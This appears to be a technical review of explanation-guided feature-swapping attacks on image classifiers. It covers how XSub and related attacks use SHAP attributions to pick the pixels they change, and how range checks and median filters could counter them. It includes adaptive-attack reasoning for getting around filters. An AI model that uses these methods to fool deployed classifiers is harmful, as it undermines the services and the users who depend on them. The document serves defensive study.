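# Defending image classifiers against feature-swapping attacks guided by explanations

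## What should a reader know about classifiers, explanations and adversarial images?

A feature-swapping attack uses an explanation of an image classifier's correct answer to make it give a wrong one. The attacker uses an explanation method to find the pixels or regions that the classifier relies on, then replaces them with the pixels that matter most in an image of another class. *XSUB* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) introduced the main attack of this kind. A defender could clean the image, flag it as abnormal, check its explanation, train a more robust classifier, certify predictions, or withhold explanations from the public. Researchers have tested most of these defenses against other attacks but hardly ever against feature swapping, so readers need to know what each attack does and what the published numbers measure.

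### From pixels to a class

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for red, green and blue, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

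A classifier is a function that turns those numbers into one score per class. Most are neural networks, which consist of layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. A training program fits the weights to labelled examples. The raw scores, called logits, can be any size. A formula called softmax converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the logits for a picture are 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and −1.0 for truck, the probabilities are about 81%, 18% and under 1%, and the classifier answers "cat".

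The margin, here 1.5, is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Any alteration that makes the margin negative changes the classifier's answer. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that change only a few pixels, defines a successful attack as one that makes the margin negative.

An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer, usually while a person would still recognise the original object. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as evasion, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. The best-known simple attack is the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each input value changes. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's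 error, then moves every value one small fixed step in that direction. XSub is an untargeted attack, which means that any wrong label will do, whereas a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

### How an attribution scores the pixels

An attribution is an explanation that scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the prediction. XSub uses SHAP, a family of attribution methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It treats the features as the team members and divides the prediction among them.

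Suppose someone cuts a cat picture into three regions and runs the classifier on every combination of them, blanking out the rest. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Visible regions | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| ears | 40% |
| whiskers | 30% |
| background | 10% |
| ears and whiskers | 82% |
| ears and background | 46% |
| whiskers and background | 30% |
| all three | 91% |

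How much the ears add depends on what is already visible. On their own they add 30 points. They add 52 once the whiskers are there, 36 once the background is there, and 61 if they come last. Three regions can appear in six different orders. The ears come first in two of the six and last in two; they come second after the whiskers in one, and second after the background in one. Averaging over the orders therefore means weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

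ears = 30/3 + 52/6 + 36/6 + 61/3 = 45 points

The same sum gives the whiskers 32 points and the background 4. Together that makes 81, which is exactly the distance from 10% with nothing visible to 91% with everything visible. For *n* features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the size of the set, and v is the classifier's output when only that set is visible. Lundberg and Lee call the exact adding-up local accuracy. They proved that only one additive attribution has this property along with two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score cannot fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

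The 45 points are an average, though, and an attacker faces one particular picture. Blanking out the ears in the full image lowers the score by 61 points, and the table doesn't show what happens when a dog's ears replace the cat's. An attribution is therefore a good guide to which part of an image to change, but a much less direct guide to what the change will do.

SHAP programs also have to approximate when they explain real images. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and for the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture that number has 309 digits. The programs therefore sample some of the combinations or, in a variant called Deep SHAP, pass contributions backwards through the network's layers. They also need a value for each "missing" pixel, since a network cannot take a gap as input. Lundberg and Lee average over the values those pixels might have had. A common shortcut treats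 the pixels as independent of one another, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are plainly related.

Other attribution methods skip the averaging over combinations. A saliency map scores each pixel only by the size of its gradient, which is how strongly a tiny change to the pixel would affect the output. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real picture. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), blanks out different combinations of patches and fits a simple model to the results, with weights that its designers chose by rule of thumb. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients that reach the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image) to produce a coarse map of important regions.

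### Three attacks that are easy to confuse

Feature swapping is one way to use an explanation to change an image's label. It takes features from a donor image, a picture of another class, but an attacker can also use an explanation without a donor. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) selected pixels with large SHAP values and shifted each one in proportion to its SHAP value. On a set of animal faces, the classifier then got 73% of the images wrong, compared with 52% under the fast gradient sign method. On a cats-and-dogs set with a far larger network, the SHAP attack was the less effective of the two, with 89% wrong compared with 98%. The comparison is rough because they set the strength of both attacks by eye. The percentages are also only a rough guide to feature swapping, since no pixels came from another picture.

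Their reasoning carries over better. Pixels in a photograph are correlated, so blanking out everything that supports "cat" can leave a cat-shaped hole that the network still classifies as a cat. Mollard and colleagues concluded that the attacker should also strengthen the evidence against the class. A donor image can supply that evidence.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, change the explanation for a classifier's prediction without changing the predicted label. They start almost exactly as XSub does, by finding the class that the classifier ranks second for a picture, taking an image that the classifier confidently places in that class, and using an attribution to find that image's most important pixel values. Then they blend these faintly into the picture, at 3 to 15% strength. The explanation changed far more than it did under random noise of the same strength. Pesce and colleagues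 imagine the victim as a doctor who receives the correct diagnosis with the wrong part of the scan highlighted. They rejected replacing the pixels outright because it would be easy to see and would change the prediction, whereas a feature-swapping attacker wants the prediction to change.

A defence that catches this kind of tampering has passed a test on faint blends that keep the label, whereas a swap changes the label and strongly alters the pixels it touches. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists the reverse kind of attack, which changes the prediction while keeping the explanation similar. Such attacks make it harder to catch a wrong label by looking at its explanation.

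In a **backdoor attack**, the attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that the classifier behaves normally until an image contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the original demonstration, the trigger was a small patch. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test images. Vu and colleagues also describe a backdoor version of XSub, in which the swapped pixels serve as the trigger. This can cause confusion, because many detectors of "poisoned" images look for the traces that a trigger leaves in a classifier with corrupted training, whereas an ordinary feature swap targets a clean classifier. Filtering the training data would therefore not stop an ordinary swap, and a detector that works on backdoors needs to be tested against swaps before anyone relies on it to catch them.

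### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can compute exact gradients and run any explanation method on their own computer. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial service, but NIST recommends assuming it in tests because it shows the worst case.

An attacker with black-box access can only send in pictures and read the outputs. Some services return a probability for every class, and the attacker can estimate gradients from how these probabilities change when the picture changes. Others return only the top label, so the attacker has to find the boundary between classes by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods of both kinds typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per picture, though that many queries can still cost money or look suspicious. Some attackers have partial knowledge that falls between white-box and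 black-box access, such as knowing the network's design but not its weights.

XSub assumes that the attacker can see the classifier's explanations as well as its outputs. Some services do publish an explanation with each prediction, to earn trust or to meet transparency rules. This saves the attacker most of the searching, so the number of queries per attacked picture stays constant. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of security problems around explanations, Pachl, Langer and colleagues judge that attacks that use explanations to change predictions are more feasible than attacks on the explanations themselves, partly because most of the latter require access to the model's internals.

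This kind of access is not sharply distinct from plain black-box access. LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP need only the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a picture, so an attacker who can submit enough queries can produce the explanations without the service's help. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations to extract private information, found that some attacks still work after a service stops providing explanations, because attackers generate their own. This suggests that hiding explanations would make feature-swapping attacks harder, but evidence from privacy attacks cannot establish how much harder.

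### A little everywhere, or a lot in a few places

Most research on robust classifiers assumes an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per value, about 3% of the range. A sparse attack changes few pixels, each by any amount within the valid range. Feature swapping with a small K (the number of features, here pixels, swapped) is much more like a sparse attack.

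Robustness to small changes across a whole image is a poor guide to robustness to large changes in a few pixels. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on adversarial images with their correct labels. It reached 92.44% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 67.31% when an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested a network of the same design from Wang and colleagues, but let the attacker change 20 of the 1,024 pixels freely. Accuracy fell to 3.1%. Across five networks built to withstand small changes everywhere, accuracy fell to between 3.1% and 8.5%.

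A sparse attacker can change each value up to 32 times more than the 8/255 limit allows, but its maximum total change is smaller. Changing 20 pixels with three channels each allows at most 60 units of change, while the 8/255 limit allows about 96 across all 3,072 values. Training against tiny changes teaches the network to keep the same answer when every value stays close to the original, and a pixel that goes from black to white is outside that range.

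None of these figures comes from feature swaps. The 20-pixel attacker had the model's weights, could choose any colours, and got up to 10,000 tries per picture, whereas a plain swap takes its colours from a donor image and gets one try. Accuracy against a swap of the same size should therefore be higher, but only a test on swaps could show by how much.

### Reading the scores of a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack, like the 67.31% above. It depends heavily on the attack, and the same design scored 3.1% against a different one. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong. Some papers attack only images that the classifier originally got right, which changes the rate. Under attack, Wang and colleagues' network misclassifies 27% of the images it originally got right, but 33% of all attacked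 images.

Detectors need other measures, such as the detection rate and the false positive rate. Suppose a detector gives each picture a suspicion score and flags any picture that scores above 0.5. Four attacked pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five clean ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The detector flags three attacked pictures, a detection rate of 75%, and one clean picture, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but cuts the detection rate to 50%.

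AUC (the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate) measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random attacked picture scores higher than a random clean one. In this example, the attacked picture scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable. With the threshold lowered to 0.35, this one catches every attack and its false positive rate stays at 20%, but if one picture in a thousand is an attack, that rate produces about 200 false alarms for each real attack.

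All these scores also depend on what the attacker knew. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. For instance, it might choose which pixels to swap so that the suspicion score stays low. A detection rate measured against an attacker who didn't know about the detector is a much weaker result than one measured against an adaptive attack, and NIST notes that stronger attacks have broken many published defences that looked good under weak tests.

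## How does a feature-swapping attack work, and how often does it succeed?

XSub's success rate on CIFAR-10 ranges from about 10% to 96%, depending on how many pixels the attacker swaps and how much it amplifies their values. The rate is about 10% when the attacker replaces one pixel with another without amplifying it. In the settings with higher rates, the size of the change may matter more than where the new pixel came from, but Vu and colleagues ran no experiment that separates the two effects. Their paper also contains errors that affect what a defender should prepare for.

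### How XSub builds the altered picture

The attacker submits an image that the classifier labels correctly and receives the label and an attribution. The attacker then picks another class at random, draws several images of that class and obtains their attributions. Each pixel has a score for each colour channel, so the attacker adds these to get one total per pixel. The attacker chooses the image containing the pixel with the highest total as the donor.

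This rule uses only one pixel from each candidate image, so an image with one very influential pixel ranks above an image in which a hundred pixels each contribute a fair amount. That makes sense when the attacker plans to swap one pixel, but less sense when the attacker plans to swap 90.

Next, the attacker ranks the pixels in both images by attribution and replaces the original's top K pixels with the donor's top K. The attacker matches them by rank, regardless of position, so the donor's most important pixel replaces the original's most important pixel. If the classifier recognises a cat by its eyes and a truck by its bumper, the bumper's colours end up scattered around the cat's eyes, but the bumper's shape is lost.

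Vu and colleagues write the operation as

x′ = x − α δ(x, K) + β δ(G, K)

Here x is the original picture and G is the donor. The term δ(x, K) is an image that keeps the values of the original's top K pixels and is zero everywhere else, and δ(G, K) is the same for the donor. Alpha scales the pixel values the attacker removes, and beta scales the ones the attacker adds. When both are 0, the picture is unchanged, and when both are 1, the result is meant to be a plain swap.

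The attack needs few queries because the attacker can choose one donor per class in advance and reuse it. After that, the attacker needs only the label and attribution of each new picture. XSub doesn't check whether the altered picture fools the classifier, or try another donor if it doesn't, so the published success rates are for a single attempt. An attacker who tried a donor from each of the nine other classes would succeed at least as often but would need a few more queries.

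### What the experiments found

Vu and colleagues attacked a small network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and a much deeper one on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, at 128 by 128 pixels. The networks correctly classified 82% and 88% of clean images, respectively. The researchers computed attributions with DeepExplainer, the SHAP program for neural networks. They tried alpha and beta values from 1 to 200 and K values from 1 to 120, and averaged the results over ten runs.

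| Dataset | K | Alpha | Beta | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 79.62% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 100 | 1 | 80.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 1 | 3 | 96.01% |

Two entries are partly inferred. Vu and colleagues give 10.30% as the starting point when alpha rises from 1 to 100, but they don't state beta. It was presumably 1, as it was at the other end of that comparison. The Imagenette rate is calculated from their backdoor result on the same dataset, 75.31%, which is 5.01 points lower than the Imagenette rate.

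At K = 90, the attacker changes about 9% of a CIFAR-10 picture. The 96.01% figure is also for beta = 3, which makes the inserted values three times the donor's. Vu and colleagues plotted the results for a plain swap (beta = 1) but gave no number. They also report that tampering becomes visible on CIFAR-10 from about K = 30, so they ran their later experiments with one pixel. On Imagenette, 30 pixels are under 0.2% of the picture and much harder to see.

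Success dropped slightly at K = 120. Vu and colleagues suggest that the pixels ranked 91st to 120th matter little, so swapping them is close to random and leads to "confusion rather than misclassification". This would explain why success stops rising, but it is a less convincing explanation for the drop, since the extra swaps must have pushed some pictures back to the correct label.

The one-pixel result at alpha 100 is the paper's main selling point, but it is weak evidence about feature swapping. Suppose the original's top pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the donor's has 0.3. The attacker subtracts 80 and adds 0.3, which leaves the pixel at about −79, a value that no ordinary image file can hold. A different donor image would barely change the result. The measurements are consistent with this. With alpha at 100, the success rate stayed between 74.57% and 79.62% as beta varied from 1 to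 100, and it was highest at the lowest beta.

Beta does matter when alpha is small. With alpha between 1 and 5, raising beta from 1 to 100 added 47 to 67 percentage points. But multiplying a donor pixel by 100 also produces an extreme value, and one taken from anywhere might do the same damage. Two simple controls would have helped. Swapping randomly chosen pixels would show what the attribution adds, and taking the pixels from a random donor would show what the selection rule adds. Vu and colleagues argue that their donor makes the changes "subtle but impactful" compared with a random one, but they report neither control.

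The backdoor version did worse than the ordinary attack. Vu and colleagues altered 10% of the training pictures with K = 1, alpha = 100 and beta = 1, and retrained the classifiers. The success rate on CIFAR-10 was then 75.54%, about four points lower than against the clean classifier. Accuracy on untouched pictures also fell, from 82% to 74.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 88% to 82.04% on Imagenette, which made the attack easier to notice.

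### Where the donor's pixels land

The formula and the description in words define different attacks. The description moves the donor's pixel to the position of the original's pixel, while the formula keeps it at its own coordinates, because δ(G, K) is non-zero only there. Suppose that, in the example above, alpha = beta = 1 and the original has a brightness of 0.5 at the position of the donor's top pixel.

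| | Original's top pixel | Spot of the donor's top pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Swap as described in words | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Swap by the formula | 0 | 0.8 |

The formula sets one pixel to zero and adds the donor's value to another, so it replaces a pixel only when both top pixels have the same coordinates. The meaning of zero is also unclear, because Vu and colleagues don't state whether they swap pixels before or after rescaling their pictures. Zero is black in a raw picture but the dataset's average colour in a rescaled one.

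With K = 90, the version described in words changes 90 pixels, while the formula can change 180, or nearly 18% of a CIFAR-10 picture. A defence that tolerates 90 changed pixels could therefore stop the first version and fail against the second. The formula also keeps the donor's pixels in their original arrangement, so part of a recognisable shape could survive at large K, whereas matching by rank scrambles it. Vu and colleagues' phrase for K = 1, "one-pixel substitution", suggests that they ran the version described in words, but only their code could confirm this.

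### How many pictures, and who explains them

Vu and colleagues report that they attacked only pictures the classifier originally got right, so that ordinary mistakes would not count as successes. They report 9,806 such pictures for CIFAR-10 and 3,925 for Imagenette, which is more than the classifier's accuracy implies. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so 82% accuracy should leave about 8,200. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 3,925 pictures in the entire Imagenette validation set, so 88% accuracy should leave about 3,450.

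On Imagenette, the most likely explanation is that the attack was run on the whole set, including the roughly 12% of pictures that the classifier already got wrong. Those pictures would have counted as successes before the attack. If they all stayed wrong, an overall success rate of 80.32% would mean a rate of about 78% among the pictures that the classifier originally got right, so counting them would change the headline result only slightly. It would matter much more for a weak attack with a success rate near 12%.

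The same explanation doesn't work for CIFAR-10. A set of 9,806 pictures would include at least 1,606 (16%) that the classifier gets wrong, yet the plain one-pixel swap had a success rate of only 10.30%. For the explanation to hold, the swap would have had to correct about 600 pictures by accident. It seems more likely that either the count or the accuracy figure is wrong. Vu and colleagues also write that accuracy falls slightly as alpha and beta rise in the ordinary attack, but that attack doesn't change the classifier, so it can't affect its accuracy on clean pictures. The remark would make sense for the backdoor version.

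A bigger problem is the claim that XSub is a black-box attack. Vu and colleagues call it one because, they say, SHAP has no access to the target model. That is true of the sampling versions of SHAP, but not of DeepExplainer, the program they used, which runs Deep SHAP. According to SHAP's documentation, DeepExplainer takes the model itself as an argument, either as a PyTorch model object or as the input and output of a TensorFlow model. It also needs a background dataset, for which the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 examples. Mollard and colleagues, whose attack also relies on SHAP values, call theirs a white-box attack and list access to the model among its requirements.

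XSub can still be a black-box attack if the service runs DeepExplainer itself and publishes a score for every pixel, because the attacker can then work without direct access to the model. Otherwise the attacker has to estimate the scores with extra queries. The number of queries per picture could still be formally constant, since the attacker can fix it in advance, but it could run to thousands. The experiments therefore test the attack only with good pixel-level explanations from the provider, not with explanations that an outsider has to estimate.

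An independent replication could clear up most of this, but none seems to have appeared. Vu and colleagues presented a six-page version of the paper at an IEEE conference on big data in December 2024, and its catalogue entry shows two citations. The success rates above all come from one group's experiments with one network per dataset.

### Explanation-guided attacks without a donor

*EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) uses SHAP to improve other attacks. The program takes an adversarial image made by an existing attack and looks up the SHAP score of each feature in the original picture. It undoes changes to features that counted against the correct label, unless that would make the attack fail. This leaves room for more changes elsewhere. If the classifier still gives the correct answer, the program makes small random changes to the features that supported it, and shrinks any change that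 exceeds the overall limit. Vu and colleagues compare XSub with EG-Booster, which they say succeeds only 28.87% of the time against black-box models.

EG-Booster uses only the sign of each SHAP score, whereas XSub depends on the exact ranking. SHAP's rankings can differ from run to run, but the signs vary less, and Amich and Eshete found that the classifier's predictions for the attacked pictures were almost identical across ten runs. EG-Booster needs many queries because it checks the label repeatedly during the attack. On the small network, the attack took an average of 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture with an older graphics card.

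The 28.87% is the lowest of six results on that network, and it belongs to HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only the top label.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Alone | With EG-Booster |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 14.04% | 28.87% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 83.04% | 87.45% |
| Projected gradient descent | 91.07% | 92.34% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.22% | 99.22% |

The last three attacks use the network's gradients. Projected gradient descent repeats small gradient steps while staying within a limit, and Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that works. In the first three rows, no value could change by more than 0.3, which is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit but tiny compared with an XSub attack at alpha 100. XSub's 79.62% and EG-Booster's 28.87% were therefore measured under very different limits on the attacker. The plain one-pixel swap scored 10.30%, lower than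 EG-Booster. The 28.87% may also overstate EG-Booster's success. The network misclassified 13.59% of the test pictures without any attack, so if Amich and Eshete counted those as successes, HopSkipJump on its own caused almost no new errors.

Amich and Eshete also tested a network trained on adversarial images, with the limit applied to the total size of the change. EG-Booster raised the success rate of projected gradient descent from 9.66% to 18.37%, which is some evidence that explanations also help against a hardened network. However, the boosted attack got extra attempts at each picture, which may account for part of the gain, and none of these attacks swapped features.

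The SHAP attack of Mollard and colleagues, which also has no donor, did better than the fast gradient sign method on three of their four datasets: the animal faces, handwritten digits (60% against 34%), and photographs of men and women (98% against 69%). It exploits a pattern they found in all four datasets. Pixels of medium brightness have SHAP values near zero, while very dark and very bright pixels can have large positive or negative values. They aimed to push pixels that support the correct class towards medium brightness, and pixels that oppose it towards black or white.

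Their formula does only half of this. As printed, it darkens every bright pixel with a large SHAP value and brightens every dark one, regardless of the value's sign. Pixels that oppose the correct class would also move toward the middle of the brightness range, which should weaken the evidence against that class. If the experiments followed the formula, the attack succeeded by removing evidence both for and against the correct class. The central idea of feature swapping is to add evidence for another class, and the results don't show whether that helps, so the attack is a poor substitute for a direct test.

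### Donor pixels that leave the label alone

Pesce and colleagues are clearer about where donor pixels go. Their attack, eXIAA, works on individual colour values. At the donor's most important values, the new picture is

(1 − a) × original + a × donor

Here *a* is the blending strength, and the rest of the picture stays unchanged. The donor's values keep their own coordinates, as in XSub's formula, but the attacker blends them with the existing values instead of adding them. The attacker then clips the result to the valid range. Pesce and colleagues keep the coordinates because an attribution depends on how pixels are arranged as well as on their colours.

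Their comparison with random noise, a control that XSub lacks, gave different results for different networks. With *a* at 0.15 and the top 20% of the donor's positively scored values, the SHAP explanation of a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) changed by 169%, against 105% for noise. These percentages are the total change across the picture divided by the size of the original explanation, so they can exceed 100%. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the figures were 92% and 83%. With only the top 1% of values, the donor changed ResNet-18's explanation by 31% and noise changed it by 36%. Features from a well-chosen donor image therefore don't always change the explanation more than noise does, at least when the attacker uses few of them and blends them faintly.

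In the 20% setting, the attack changed the classifier's confidence in its original answer by 8 to 9 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 points for noise. So donor features had some effect on the prediction even at 15% strength. A full-strength swap should have a larger effect, but how often it would change the label can't be determined from these experiments.

Pesce and colleagues also tested how to choose a donor. On CIFAR-10, donors from the class that the classifier ranked second changed the explanation at least as much as donors from other classes, and donors that the classifier labelled with high confidence worked better than those it labelled less confidently. XSub picks the donor's class at random. If donors from the second-ranked class are also better at changing labels, which nobody seems to have tested, an attacker could improve on XSub by using them, provided that the service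 reveals which class ranks second.

### Swapping whole regions

An attacker can also paste in a recognisable object instead of altering scattered pixels. *Activation Atlas*, which Carter and colleagues published in 2019, is a visual map of the features that an ImageNet classifier learned. They used it to find a surprising overlap between baseballs and great white sharks. When they pasted a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the classifier labelled the picture "great white shark". In 2022 Casper and colleagues automated the search for such copy/paste attacks. They generated artificial patches that fooled the classifier, then looked for natural images that produced similar activity inside the network, and found hundreds of working combinations.

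These attacks use explanations of the classifier as a whole rather than of its answer to one picture, and they need access to its inner layers. A person can usually spot the pasted object, but its pixels have ordinary colours and so do their neighbours. A filter that looks for isolated or impossible pixel values could therefore catch XSub at alpha 100 but miss a pasted baseball. The object can also belong to a different class from the one the attacker wants, as when the baseball made the classifier label the picture a shark.

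Feature swapping can also be used to explain a classifier's mistakes. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) starts with a misclassified picture and replaces some of its features with features from correctly classified pictures, repeating the step until the label is correct. The replacements then serve as an explanation of what went wrong. The method picks features that resemble the ones they replace and that contribute to the correct prediction, whereas XSub ignores resemblance and stops after one attempt. The explanation method works on the network's internal features, so an attacker who can only submit pictures couldn't copy it directly. But matching by resemblance could make a pixel or region swap harder to spot, and a defence tested only on XSub's crude replacements would not have been tested against that kind of attack.

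## Can checking and cleaning the image undo the swap?

Rejecting impossible pixel values would probably stop XSub's most successful one-pixel attacks, and simple filters should erase most isolated swapped pixels. Neither would help much against a block of ordinary-looking donor pixels or a pasted object. These are inferences, because there seems to be no published test of image cleaning on feature swaps. The measurements below come from other attacks, most of which change only one or a few pixels.

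### Values that an image file cannot hold

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs then rescale to between 0 and 1. XSub's formula doesn't keep values within that range. Suppose the original's top pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the attacker replaces it with a donor pixel of 0.8.

| Alpha | Beta | Calculation | Result | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
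| 1 | 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 − 50 + 0.8 | −48.7 | 0 (black) |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 − 50 + 80 | 30.5 | 1 (white) |

Clipping raises negative values to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. Vu and colleagues don't mention clipping, but they do report a second rescaling, in which they subtracted the dataset's average colour and divided by its spread. If they swapped pixels after that step, valid red values on CIFAR-10 would run from about −2.4 to 2.5 instead. With alpha at 100 and beta at 1, the result would still be out of range unless the original pixel was within about 0.01 of the average colour.

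An attacker who has to upload an ordinary image file couldn't deliver the pixels behind XSub's one-pixel success rates of about 80%, because saving the file would clip their values to between 0 and 1. With alpha at 100 and beta at 1, the formula gives a negative value unless the donor pixel is at least 99 times as bright as the original, so clipping turns practically every attacked pixel black, whatever the donor. With both multipliers at 100, each colour channel ends up at 1 if the donor is brighter there and at 0 if it is darker, so the donor only selects one of eight colours. Clipping alters the 90-pixel attack with alpha at 1 and beta at 3 less. That attack triples the donor's values, so only those above a third are clipped to 1. Clipping doesn't affect a plain swap, because its values are always in range.

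The original one-pixel attack indicates how much damage a single valid pixel can do. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used differential evolution, a search method that imitates natural selection. They started with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour. In every round they combined existing candidates into new ones, and kept a new one only if it did better than its counterpart from the previous round. The search needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights, and it typically took more than 10,000 tries per CIFAR-10 picture. On the standard test set it changed the label of 23% to 35% of correctly classified pictures, depending on the network. Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt later repeated the attack on the same three network designs in *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*,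 and on one of them it succeeded on 358 of 801 pictures, or 45%.

Summaries often cite a higher figure, 68%. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the CIFAR-10 result. Su and colleagues got this figure using a version of the dataset with extra noise, from the competition site Kaggle, and they included pictures that the networks already got wrong.

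XSub's 80% success rate from a single attempt is far higher than the rate achieved with thousands of tries using valid pixel values on the standard test set. The gap is wider for larger images, where Su and colleagues fooled an ImageNet network 16% of the time and XSub succeeded about 80% of the time on Imagenette. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that most of XSub's one-pixel success comes from using impossible pixel values.

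Clipping can ruin a sparse attack. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) adapted an existing method to change as few pixels as possible. The adapted method fooled an ImageNet network almost 100% of the time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. When they clipped the results to the valid range, its success rate fell to 13%. Clipping hardly affects an attack that changes every pixel slightly, because few values go out of range, but a sparse attack depends on a handful of large changes.

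Modas and colleagues responded with a new attack that stays within the limits at every step, and a feature-swapping attacker could also stay within them by swapping more pixels. A range check is still worth having because it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images. A service that accepts image files gets most of the benefit automatically. One that accepts raw arrays of numbers should reject out-of-range values instead of clipping them, because clipping would leave a black or white pixel and remove clear evidence of tampering.

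### Median filters and the majority of a window

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Suppose an attacker has turned one pixel white in a grey area:

```
0.48  0.50  0.51
0.49  1.00  0.52
0.50  0.53  0.47
```

In order, the nine values are 0.47, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 1.00. The median is the fifth value, 0.50, so the white pixel becomes grey again. An averaging filter would give 0.56 and leave a smudge. The median also doesn't depend on how extreme the odd value is. If the centre were −48.7, the median would still be 0.50, while the average would be about −5.

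The median filter works as long as the swapped pixels are a minority in the window. If four of the nine pixels are white, the fifth value in order is still an original one, but if five are white, the fifth value is white and the filter spreads the attacker's colour instead of removing it.

How much of the swap the filter removes depends on where the swapped pixels are. If 90 of them landed at random on a CIFAR-10 picture, fewer than one window in a thousand would contain five, and the filter would remove nearly all of the swap. But the most important pixels probably lie close together on the object. In the worst case, they would form a solid 9 by 10 block. If the block had a single colour, the filter would change only its four corners. If the donor colours were mixed, the filter would blend them without restoring the original. Removing the whole block would require a window of about 15 by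 15 pixels, nearly half the width of the picture.

Median filtering works less well on real pictures than in the grey example, even when the attack changes only one pixel. Arvidsson and colleagues applied a 3-by-3 median filter to their attacked pictures, and on the network mentioned above it restored the correct label for 203 of the 358. Across their networks it corrected about half. The filter should have removed nearly every attacked pixel, so the most likely reason for the remaining errors is that it also altered the other 1,023 pixels in each picture. They saw it turn some correct answers into wrong ones but left those cases out of their results, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

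Morshed and colleagues credit this kind of smoothing with raising the AUC to 0.982. In the original paper, 0.982 is the AUC for ordinary classification, without a filter, by a network trained on rotated, shifted and zoomed images.

Filtering should damage clean pictures less as they get larger, because a 3-by-3 window covers almost 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.02% of a 224-by-224 one. One entrant described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) put a median filter in front of several adversarially trained networks and found no loss of accuracy on clean ImageNet-style pictures. But *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) tested services that screen for pornographic, violent and political pictures, and found that filters lowered the models' accuracy. The median filter did resist most salt-and-pepper attacks, which scatter black and white dots over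 a picture. This is useful here because a clipped XSub picture would contain much the same kind of dots.

An attacker who knows about the filter can treat it as the first layer of the classifier and attack the two together, as *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes. On handwritten digits with a 3-by-3 filter, this produced a working adversarial image for every original, with no more distortion on average than without a filter. The attacker in that test could change any number of pixels. One limited to a few would have to place them side by side so that they form a majority in at least one filter window, which is harder, but an attacker could work out the need for it. If the service computes its attributions for the filter and classifier together, it might even help the attacker, because those attributions will favour pixels whose influence survives the filter.

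### Coarser colours and JPEG

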